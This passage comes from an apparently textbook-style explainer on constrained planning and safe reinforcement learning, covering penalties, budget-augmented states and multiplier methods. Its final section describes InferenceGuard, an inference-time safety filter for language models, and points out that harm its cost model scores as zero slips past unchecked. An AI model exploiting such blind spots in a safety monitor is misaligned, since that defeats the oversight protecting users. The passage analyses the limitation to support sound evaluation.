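The zero is there because a later refund cannot undo an earlier overspend. If the current action costs 5 and the next step is certain to refund 3, the highest running total from here on is 5, not 2.

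The part of the condition about next states keeps each update manageable. With ten possible next states and 100 levels of demand, there are $100^{10}$ ways to assign demands. Instead of comparing them all, McMahan runs a small recursion inside each update, choosing the demand for one next state at a time and carrying forward the reward promised so far, rounded down. If that running sum also has 100 levels, the inner recursion compares only $10 \times 100 \times 100 = 100{,}000$ options for each action.

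A limit on the probability of exceeding a budget does not meet the condition. Suppose one tail always costs 1 and another costs 0 or 3 with equal probability. The first never exceeds the budget if 1 unit is left, but always does if nothing is left. The second exceeds it half of the time in either case. Which tail is safer therefore depends on past spending, so no single number computed from a tail can rank them. Adding past spending to the state would solve this, but it would bring back the large table. If failure instead means entering an unsafe state, a safety flag turns the probability of failure into an expected cost, which does meet the condition.

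McMahan's algorithm either reports correctly that no deterministic policy meets the cap or returns one that does. In one version, the expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, and the running time is at most proportional to

$$\frac{H^7 S^5 A\, r_{\max}^3}{\varepsilon^3},$$

where $A$ is the number of actions and $r_{\max}$ is the largest size of any reward. This is polynomial only if $r_{\max}$ is not exponentially large. Another version guarantees a fraction $1 - \varepsilon$ of the best reward and depends only on the logarithm of the range of rewards, but it requires that no reward be negative. McMahan argues that these assumptions are unavoidable, since without a bound on rewards the problem contains knapsack problems that have no efficient approximation within a fixed amount.

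However, the method can be too slow to use. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the bound by 128. Rounding errors build up over next states as well as steps, so the grid width has to be $\varepsilon/(H(S+1)+1)$. For ten steps, ten states, rewards of up to 10 and $\varepsilon = 1$, the width is 1/111 and there are 22,200 levels of demand. The formula gives $10^{15}$ operations per action, though McMahan describes a way to reduce the running time. If the costs are small whole numbers and the cap is an anytime cap, the exact table of totals is a much better choice.

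*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) covers more constraints by allowing small violations. Its polynomial-time algorithm achieves the optimal reward and exceeds the constraint by at most $\varepsilon$. It works for chance, expectation, almost-sure and anytime constraints. It can also handle several constraints at once, even of different types, whereas McMahan notes that his 2024 scheme handles only one. Handling several does not contradict the partition proof, which applies only when both budgets must hold exactly. Matching lower bounds show that no polynomial-time method can give a better guarantee unless P = NP.

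Finding a policy that satisfies the constraints can also be hard when there are several decision-makers. McMahan (2025) proves in *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* that it is NP-hard even for two players with directly opposed interests, and gives a polynomial-time approximation.

### Dropping dominated plans

Some partial plans cannot lead to a better result than others, and a program can delete them without any loss. The usual example is the shortest path with a resource limit, such as the fastest route whose tolls stay within a budget. The program extends routes one road at a time and lists the time and toll of each route that reaches a junction. Suppose three routes reach the same junction:

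| Route | Minutes so far | Toll so far |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 |
| B | 12 | 2 |
| C | 13 | 3 |

Route B *dominates* route C because it is faster and cheaper. A driver who takes B can afford any onward road that a driver who takes C can, and would arrive a minute sooner. The program can therefore delete C. It has to keep both A and B, because A is faster but B leaves more money for later tolls.

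The amount of work saved by dominance pruning varies widely. If every item in a knapsack problem is worth exactly its weight, a more valuable selection is always heavier, so no selection dominates another. Pruning therefore doesn't remove the worst-case hardness.

A backward recursion can use a similar shortcut when total cost is capped, because a higher cost so far never increases the best remaining reward. If the totals 10 and 20 have the same value in some state, then every total between them also has that value, and the program can skip those totals.

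Pruning gives wrong answers in several situations:

- **The plans differ in another part of the record.** If a courier may visit each site only once, a faster and cheaper route may have used up a site that a slower route can still visit. A bill with a peak charge requires comparing the peaks as well as the charges so far.
- **Using less can be a disadvantage.** An aircraft may have to burn fuel before it is light enough to land. A plan that has burned less fuel may then lack a continuation that another plan has.
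- **The difference came from chance.** Suppose a toll is randomly 2 or 4. Having paid 4 is worse, but the driver can't choose to have paid 2, so the policy still needs an instruction for that case. A program may discard inferior choices but not unlucky outcomes.

### Gridding continuous quantities

Positions, battery charges and costs can take any value in a range, so a program has to divide each range into cells. Each added quantity multiplies the total number of cells. In the delivery-robot experiment by Schmid and colleagues, the grid of positions and accumulated costs had 562,500 states. The program tried 50 actions in each state, with 500 simulated outcomes per action, over 15 steps, or about $2 \times 10^{11}$ lookups per pass. Another quantity divided into 50 cells would lengthen a pass from under two minutes to more than an hour.

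A solution on the grid may not be feasible in the original problem. Jones and Peet move each next state to the nearest grid point, which slightly changes the dynamics. To get a usable policy, they look up the action for the grid point nearest to the true state, then replace it with the closest action that the original constraints allow. They show that the resulting policies approach the optimum as the grid becomes finer.

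Rounding a running record to the nearest level needs care because the errors may not cancel. If each of 50 steps costs 0.4 and the levels are 1 apart, every cost rounds to zero, so the record still shows zero when the true total is 20.

Schmid and colleagues bound how much safety the grid can cost. If a policy is safe with probability $\alpha$ on the grid, its probability of safety in the original system is at least

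$$\alpha - N h_x M \bar\mu \Delta,$$

where $N$ is the number of steps, $M$ is the number of cells, $\bar\mu$ is the volume of the largest cell and $\Delta$ is the greatest distance across a cell. The constant $h_x$ limits how quickly the probability density of the next state can change as the current state changes. On a regular grid $M\bar\mu$ is roughly the volume of the safe region, so halving the cell size halves the possible loss. To guarantee a safety of $\alpha$, a planner can add the loss to the requirement and solve for that stricter target, as long as the target stays below 1.

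The bound can be too weak to use. In the robot experiment, the noise in the robot's position implies that $h_x$ is at least about 24. The area is about 100 before subtracting obstacles, and the distance across a cell is 0.28. The bound on the loss in probability is then about $15 \times 24 \times 100 \times 0.28 \approx 10{,}000$, although no probability can fall by more than 1. Even bringing the bound below 0.4, the largest loss a 60% requirement could allow, would take more than a trillion cells.

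The practical alternative is to simulate the policy in the original system, as Schmid and colleagues did 1,000 times for each policy. With a success rate near 60%, that many runs give an estimate accurate to about three percentage points. Simulation gives weaker evidence about rare failures, because even if all 1,000 runs succeed, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%.

The simulated controller should update its record by the same rule as the recursion. Schmid and colleagues add the cost assigned to the cell rather than the cost incurred, and McMahan and Zhu's controller applies the same rounding as the table. A controller that tracks exact totals may reach entries that the recursion never computed.

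### Signs that an approximation has failed

A plan may appear feasible only because the grid is coarse. Suppose a vehicle has to drive two legs that use 2.1 litres each and has 4 litres of fuel. No lawful plan exists, but rounding down hides this on the first four grids:

| Grid width | Recorded fuel use | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Feasible |
| 1/2 | 4 | Feasible |
| 1/4 | 4 | Feasible |
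| 1/8 | 4 | Feasible |
| 1/16 | 4.125 | Infeasible |

Agreement between two grids therefore does not prove that their answer is correct. If no policy is lawful when rounding down, then no lawful policy exists, and any policy that is lawful when rounding up is also lawful without rounding. If there is a solution when rounding down but none when rounding up, the question is still open, and the planner needs a finer grid or an exact calculation.

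Halving the width can also expose bugs, because a correct program's reported value can change in only one direction. When the program rounds down, a finer grid can only raise the recorded costs, so the value must fall or stay the same. When it rounds up, the value must rise or stay the same.

Another warning sign is a sharp change in value near the budget, like the drop from 9 to 7 when the worker with three jobs loses a minute. McMahan and Zhu give an example in which the only rewarding action uses the entire budget $B$, so any reduction in the budget brings the best reward down to zero. Near such a jump, a guarantee to do as well as the best policy with a budget of $B - \varepsilon$ may be of little use.

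One can look for a jump by solving the problem for $B - \varepsilon$, $B$ and $B + \varepsilon$. If the record is the budget left, a single table that covers those starting values contains all three answers. If the answers differ widely, the planner should find out how exact the limit is. A small overspend is harmless if the worker can stay one minute late. But if the limit is the capacity of a fuel tank, the policy must never exceed it, and the planner may need exact costs to avoid losing the better plan.

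## Turning the constraint into a penalty for a learning system

The recursions for constrained problems require a list of the outcomes that can follow each action, and most also require their probabilities. A reinforcement learner starts without this information, so it tries actions, observes the next state and a reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. Standard learning programs accept only states and rewards, so the designer has to encode a constraint in the states, the rewards, or both. The most common approach is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a trajectory breaks the constraint.

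### How large the penalty must be

Take an almost-sure constraint in a problem with finitely many states, actions and steps, and suppose that the state includes any record the constraint needs. Each trajectory that breaks the constraint loses $M$ once. Let $R$ be the difference between the largest and smallest total reward of any trajectory, and let $q$ be the smallest positive probability with which any deterministic policy breaks the constraint. If some policy never breaks it, a penalty is large enough when

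$$M > \frac{R}{q}.$$

A deterministic policy that can break the constraint loses at least $qM$ on average. This is more than $R$, so the policy scores below every lawful one. Lawful policies incur no penalty, so the best of them has the highest score. Randomising doesn't help, because a randomised policy's score is an average of the scores of deterministic ones.

Designers seldom know $q$, but the smallest positive transition probability $p$ gives a lower limit. From a fixed starting state, any trajectory of $T$ steps that can occur has a probability of at least $p^T$, so $q \ge p^T$. With a value range of 10, five steps and a smallest transition probability of 0.1,

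$$\frac{R}{q} \le \frac{10}{0.1^5} = 1{,}000{,}000,$$

and any penalty above one million is enough. The true requirement can be much smaller. If the only risky policy earns 0.5 more than the best lawful one and fails once in 100,000 runs, a penalty above 50,000 removes its advantage.

The three jobs with a strict four-hour limit involve no chance, so $q = 1$. Accepting all three takes seven hours and earns 16, while the best plan within the limit earns 9, so the penalty for an overrun must be above 7. With a penalty of 6, the seven-hour plan would still score 10, and the learner would choose it.

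If no policy can satisfy the constraint, a recursion that uses $-\infty$ shows this, but a learner with a finite penalty still returns a policy, so one has to measure how often that policy breaks the constraint. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) describes work from 2022 by Castellano and co-workers on learning the smallest budget that some policy can keep to. The 2022 guarantee, like the penalty bound, assumes a positive lower limit on the nonzero probabilities.

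### Why large penalties are hard to learn from

Suppose the penalty is one million and an action breaks the constraint once in 100,000 runs, so its expected loss is 10 per run. A learner that tries the action in 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of seeing no violation, in which case it rates the action as if it were safe. A single violation would lower its average by 100, ten times the true expected loss. Estimating the loss with a standard error of 1 would take about ten million runs.

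Large penalties are also hard for neural networks to fit on the same scale as ordinary rewards. If most rewards lie between 0 and 1, a rare value of $-1{,}000{,}000$ dominates the fitting error, and correcting for it can disturb the estimates for nearby safe states. An action filter avoids these difficulties by removing unsafe actions, but building one requires a list of the outcomes that can follow each action.

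### Constraints that no reward can express

In general, a fixed penalty of any size cannot reproduce a cap on an average or on a probability. When the worker may exceed four hours on at most 10% of lists, the best policy earns 9.7, but any penalty other than 7 makes the learner overrun on every list or on none. At a penalty of 7, every overrun rate from 0 to 100% gives the same score, so the learner has no reason to choose 10%. The multiplier method solves this by mixing policies, and the mixing is not part of the reward.

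Yu and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper by Jiang and co-workers, which gives conditions on a penalty that ensure the resulting optimal policy satisfies an expected-cost or chance constraint. That policy may not be the best one that satisfies the constraint. In the example, a penalty of 8 keeps the overrun rate below 10%, but the worker earns 9 instead of 9.7.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved a more general limit in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. For some sets of acceptable policies, no reward on the current state and action makes every policy in the set better than every policy outside it. In the example of the driver whom a coin sends north or south, suppose we would accept a policy that uses only the north shortcut or only the south shortcut, but not one that uses both or neither. Let $n$ be the extra reward for taking the north shortcut when the driver is on the north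 road, and let $s$ be the corresponding reward for the south.

- Using only the north shortcut must beat using neither, so $n > 0$.
- Using only the south shortcut must beat using neither, so $s > 0$.
- Using both then earns more than using either one alone.

No values of $n$ and $s$ work. Abel and colleagues also gave polynomial-time algorithms that either construct a suitable reward or establish that none exists.

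Adding a record of past choices to the state removes this limit for some rules. Suppose a courier may take either of two roads out but must return by the same one. A reward that depends only on the current leg and the chosen road cannot express this rule, for the same reason as above. If the state on the way back includes the road taken out, a reward of 1 for matching it is enough. A record does not help the driver at the fork, because only one history leads to each road. Records therefore let rewards express trajectory-level constraints, but not always distribution-level ones.

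### The remaining budget as part of the state

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, applied this to almost-sure caps on total cost. They add the remaining budget $z$ to what the learner observes. It starts at the cap $d$ and changes by

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma},$$

where $c_t \ge 0$ is the safety cost of the step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for safety costs. In their experiments $\gamma = 1$, so the update is a subtraction. While $z$ is zero or more, the learner receives the ordinary cost of the task, which it tries to minimise. Once $z$ is negative, it receives a fixed cost $n$ at every step instead. Both changes fit in a wrapper around the simulated environment, so the learning algorithm needs almost no modification.

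For any finite $n$, the new problem satisfies an ordinary Bellman equation, and its optimal values converge to those of the infinite-penalty problem as $n$ grows. But the optimal policy can still be unsafe at every finite $n$. Suppose an action can have any strength $u$ from 0 to 1, and that it earns $u$ but breaks the constraint with probability $u^2$. The expected score is $u - nu^2$, which is highest at $u = 1/(2n)$. The score there, $1/(4n)$, approaches the safe value of zero as $n$ grows, but the policy still breaks the constraint with probability $1/(4n^2)$. The earlier bound doesn't apply because there is no smallest positive probability of violation. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that a large $n$ may fail to approximate the safe policy in some settings.

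The paper's formula applies the penalty $n$ on steps that begin with a negative budget, so if the problem has a last step, overspending on that step goes unpenalized. With a four-hour budget, the worker could accept the first job, decline the second and accept the third. The budget would fall from 4 to 1 and then to $-1$, and the worker would keep 11, which is more than 9, the best possible within the budget. A program can prevent this by checking the budget after each action instead of before it.

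Sootla and colleagues varied $n$ on a simulated double pendulum with a budget of 40. The table reverses the sign of their task cost so that higher is better.

| Fixed cost $n$ | Mean task reward | Mean safety cost | 95th percentile of safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.87 | 37.56 | 39.68 |
| 10 | 71.68 | 38.38 | 39.47 |
| 100 | 79.29 | 37.71 | 39.69 |
| 1,000 | 83.95 | 38.15 | 39.40 |
| 10,000 | 78.95 | 38.09 | 39.50 |
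| 100,000 | 76.42 | 37.92 | 39.45 |

Even $n = 0$ works as a penalty here, because a run that exhausts its budget stops earning reward. The percentiles don't show the rarest runs, which matter most for an almost-sure constraint. Sootla and colleagues report that raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of outliers in safety cost, while values of 10,000 and 100,000 added outliers in both safety and task cost, which they attribute to numerical problems.

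They also tested a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without crossing a hazard, with a budget of 20. These figures come from runs during training:

| Method | Mean task reward | Mean safety cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.89 | 16.18 | 52.00 | 55.08 |
| Multiplier on average cost | 2.96 | 19.21 | 52.00 | 55.05 |
| Multiplier on CVaR | 2.90 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 33.02 |
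| Budget in the state | 2.77 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The multiplier on average cost kept the mean below 20, but at least a tenth of its runs had a cost of 52 or more. When the state included the budget, at least 99% of runs had no cost, and the reward was slightly lower. The mean cost was 0.19, so the remaining runs must have averaged about 19 or more. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that a few runs exceeded the budget in this environment.

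On the simpler pendulum tasks, they describe the policies as safe with probability one, based on 100 test runs for each of five trained policies. Even if none of the 500 runs exceeds the budget, the true violation rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%.

The cap only sets the starting value of $z$, so one policy can work for many caps, as one table of hours left did for the worker. Policies trained with starting budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 stayed within budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably than policies trained only with a budget of 60. Removing the budget from the state but keeping the penalty made the double-pendulum policy too conservative, leaving much of its budget unused.

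### Raising the budget during training

A learner that discovers hazards by trial and error will break the constraint while it learns. To reduce these violations, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, start training with a strict budget and gradually loosen it towards the real one. They had observed that smaller budgets led to smaller bursts of safety cost early in training. Their method, Simmer, has two ways to adjust the budget.

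The first is a controller of the kind that engineers use for thermostats. After each round of training, it compares the measured cost with a planned budget for that round. It then moves the actual budget by a multiple of the current gap plus a multiple of the sum of recent gaps. In the pendulum test these multiples were 0.01 and 0.005. If the cost stays 10 below plan for three rounds, the third adjustment is

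$$0.01 \times 10 + 0.005 \times 30 = 0.25,$$

leaving out some refinements that smooth the response.

The other way uses a small, separate learning problem in which the states are budget levels and the actions are to lower, keep or raise the level. The reward is highest for lowering the budget when the main learner has clearly exceeded it, and for raising the budget when the main learner is well within it. This version does not need a planned schedule.

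On a pendulum task, both versions reduced the number of runs that broke the constraint, compared with training at the full budget throughout. The controller did better, but it had the advantage of a hand-set schedule. Neither prevented the initial burst of violations, which Sootla and colleagues consider unavoidable without further assumptions about the environment.

On harder navigation tasks they combined the schedule with a multiplier method for average costs and raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. Rewards were similar to those of the multiplier method alone, and the rate of safety cost during training was generally lower. This approach needs more training data because the learner in effect has to learn a series of policies.

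The linear program over frequencies showed that an optimal policy under an average cap needs only the state and the time, contrary to Sootla and colleagues' claim that it must also depend on the remaining budget. Adding the remaining budget to the state did improve training in their experiments. On one pendulum task, where a standard multiplier method struggled to converge, it almost eliminated violations of the average cap. The likely reason, which they give themselves, is that the learner receives information about the constraint at every step instead of only at the end of the run.

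### A separate price for each state

A single multiplier can be too high in safe states and too low in dangerous ones. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network to output a separate multiplier $\lambda(x)$ for each state $x$. They require $F(x)$, the discounted number of unsafe steps ahead from state $x$, to be zero for every starting state.

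With the usual update, a multiplier lags behind the policy. It keeps rising until the policy becomes too cautious, then falls until the violations return. A network makes these swings worse, because a change at one state also changes the multipliers at similar states. The network can also lose the multipliers it learned for hazards the current policy no longer visits.

Zhang and colleagues make two changes. They add a penalty proportional to the square of $F(x)$, which acts immediately while the multiplier is still catching up. They also stop adjusting the network directly in response to violations, and instead fit it by regression to the target

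$$\lambda_{\text{new}}(x) = \max\{0,\; \lambda(x) + \rho F(x)\},$$

where $\rho$ sets the strength of the squared penalty.

$F$ counts unsafe steps, so it can't be negative, and under the strict rule this target never falls below the current multiplier. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues allow $F$ to be as high as 0.1 and replace $F(x)$ with $F(x) - 0.1$, so the target can fall. With $\rho = 5$, a multiplier of 1 and an $F$ of 0.3 give a target of 2. If $F$ then drops to zero, the next target is 1.5. The tolerance also weakens the rule, since a state with a 10% chance of a single unsafe step satisfies it.

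They prove that the multipliers converge and that any limit of the policies is optimal. They assume that the network can represent any function, that each round finds the exact best policy, and that the reward is concave and $F$ convex in the policy. Ordinary sequential problems seldom satisfy the last condition, because the effect of one action depends on the others.

The experiments covered eight simulated robot tasks, with five training runs of four million steps on each. The method had the best overall balance of reward and safety among those compared, and its training was steadier than that of an earlier multiplier network. Replacing the regression with the usual update brought back larger swings. The learned multipliers also made physical sense. As the robot's speed increased, they rose around an obstacle, because a faster robot needs more room to brake, and fell inside it, because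 a faster robot leaves sooner.

### A penalty that is a difference of potentials

Changing a multiplier changes the reward, so the values that the program has already learned become outdated. Yu and colleagues keep the reward fixed and let a record in the state determine the penalty. They study a never-ending process in which each step has a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1 and a constraint value $g_t$ between $-1$ and 1. The long-run average of $g_t$ must be at least zero. The learner knows how rewards and constraint values depend on the state and action, but not the transition probabilities.

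The record is the net violation so far. It starts at $z_1 = 0$ and, apart from rounding to a grid, follows $z_{t+1} = z_t - g_t$. The learner receives the reward

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \Phi(z_t) - \Phi(z_{t+1}),$$

where the *potential* $\Phi$ is a function that never decreases, with $\Phi(0) = 0$. When we add up the steps, each potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

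$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde r_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t + \Phi(z_1) - \Phi(z_{T+1}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t - \Phi(z_{T+1}).$$

The learner gets a signal at every step, but its total penalty over the whole run depends only on the final net violation. If it makes up for an earlier violation, it gets that penalty back.

Yu and colleagues use a *Huber potential*, which is quadratic at first and then linear:

$$\Phi(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & z \le 0, \\ \Lambda z^2/(2W) & 0 < z \le W, \\ \Lambda(z - W/2) & z > W. \end{cases}$$

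The slope of the potential is the current penalty for one more unit of violation. With $\Lambda = 4$ and $W = 100$, going from 25 to 26 adds a penalty of 1.02, and every unit beyond 100 adds 4. A purely quadratic potential would add about 400 per unit at a violation of 10,000, but the proof requires bounded rewards.

Let $J^*$ be the best long-run average reward that a policy can earn within the constraint. With high probability, the algorithm achieves

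$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(J^* - r_t) \le \tilde O(\sqrt{T}) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{t=1}^{T}(-g_t) \le \tilde O(\sqrt{T}).$$

The first sum is the *regret*, the reward lost compared with the best lawful policy, and the second is the total net violation. $\tilde O$ omits logarithms and factors that depend on the problem. Per step, both bounds shrink roughly like $1/\sqrt{T}$, so they halve when the number of steps quadruples. The best previous efficient method for this setting had bounds of order $T^{2/3}$. At a million steps, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000, ignoring the omitted factors.

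The proof has three steps:

1. The learner faces an unconstrained problem with a fixed, bounded reward, so known techniques apply. Together with the telescoping sum, they show that the regret plus $\Phi(z_{T+1})$ is at most $\tilde O(\sqrt{T})$.
2. The potential is never negative, so the regret alone obeys the same bound.
3. A learner can beat $J^*$ by a large amount only by breaking the constraint. If $\lambda^*$ is the best multiplier, the regret is at least $-\lambda^* z_{T+1} - \tilde O(\sqrt{T})$. Therefore $\Phi(z_{T+1}) - \lambda^* z_{T+1}$ is at most $\tilde O(\sqrt{T})$. Yu and colleagues set $\Lambda$ to at least twice $\lambda^*$ and $W$ to $\sqrt{T}$, so a violation much larger than $\sqrt{T}$ would contradict this.

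The guarantee concerns the net violation over the whole run, so a long safe stretch can offset a dangerous one. It also assumes that, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good, the process can get from any state to any other under some policy. This excludes Haviv's example, where the process can never leave a chain. Setting the algorithm's parameters requires knowing how much slack some policy can achieve in the constraint and how much the starting state matters under the optimal policy. The computation grows like $T^{5/2}$, so ten times as many steps take about 316 times as long.

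Yu and colleagues tested the algorithm on a problem with eight states and two actions, over 32,000 steps and ten trials. Regret and violation both grew more slowly than the number of steps, and both were lower than with their earlier multiplier method. To encourage exploration, the algorithm adds a bonus to the value of actions it has tried only a few times. The experiment left out some factors in this bonus, and the bonus in the proof would be nearly six times as large or more. Yu and colleagues report slow growth in regret and violation for bonuses of the experimental size and smaller, so the test does not confirm the performance of the algorithm exactly as analysed.

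### Filtering what a language model writes

A language model writes its response in small pieces called tokens, so a response is a trajectory and each token is an action. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies the budget method to these trajectories. A separate *cost model* scores how harmful the text is, and the safety state tracks how much of a fixed budget remains after the text so far. A response that exhausts the budget receives a penalty.

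Ji and colleagues prove that solving the resulting decision problem with a large enough penalty keeps responses within the budget with probability approaching one. Their practical version, InferenceGuard, guides the model's choice of text as it writes, without changing its weights. They report that it outperformed earlier methods of this kind at producing responses that were both safe and useful.

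The guarantee covers only the costs that the cost model assigns. If the model scores a harmful response as zero, the response uses none of the budget, just as reading an unmarked summary left the analyst's record at "free". A safety rate measured with the same cost model would miss the same responses, so an independent test needs human judges or a different scoring model. The practical version also approximates the solution that the proof assumes, so one has to measure how often its responses exceed the budget.
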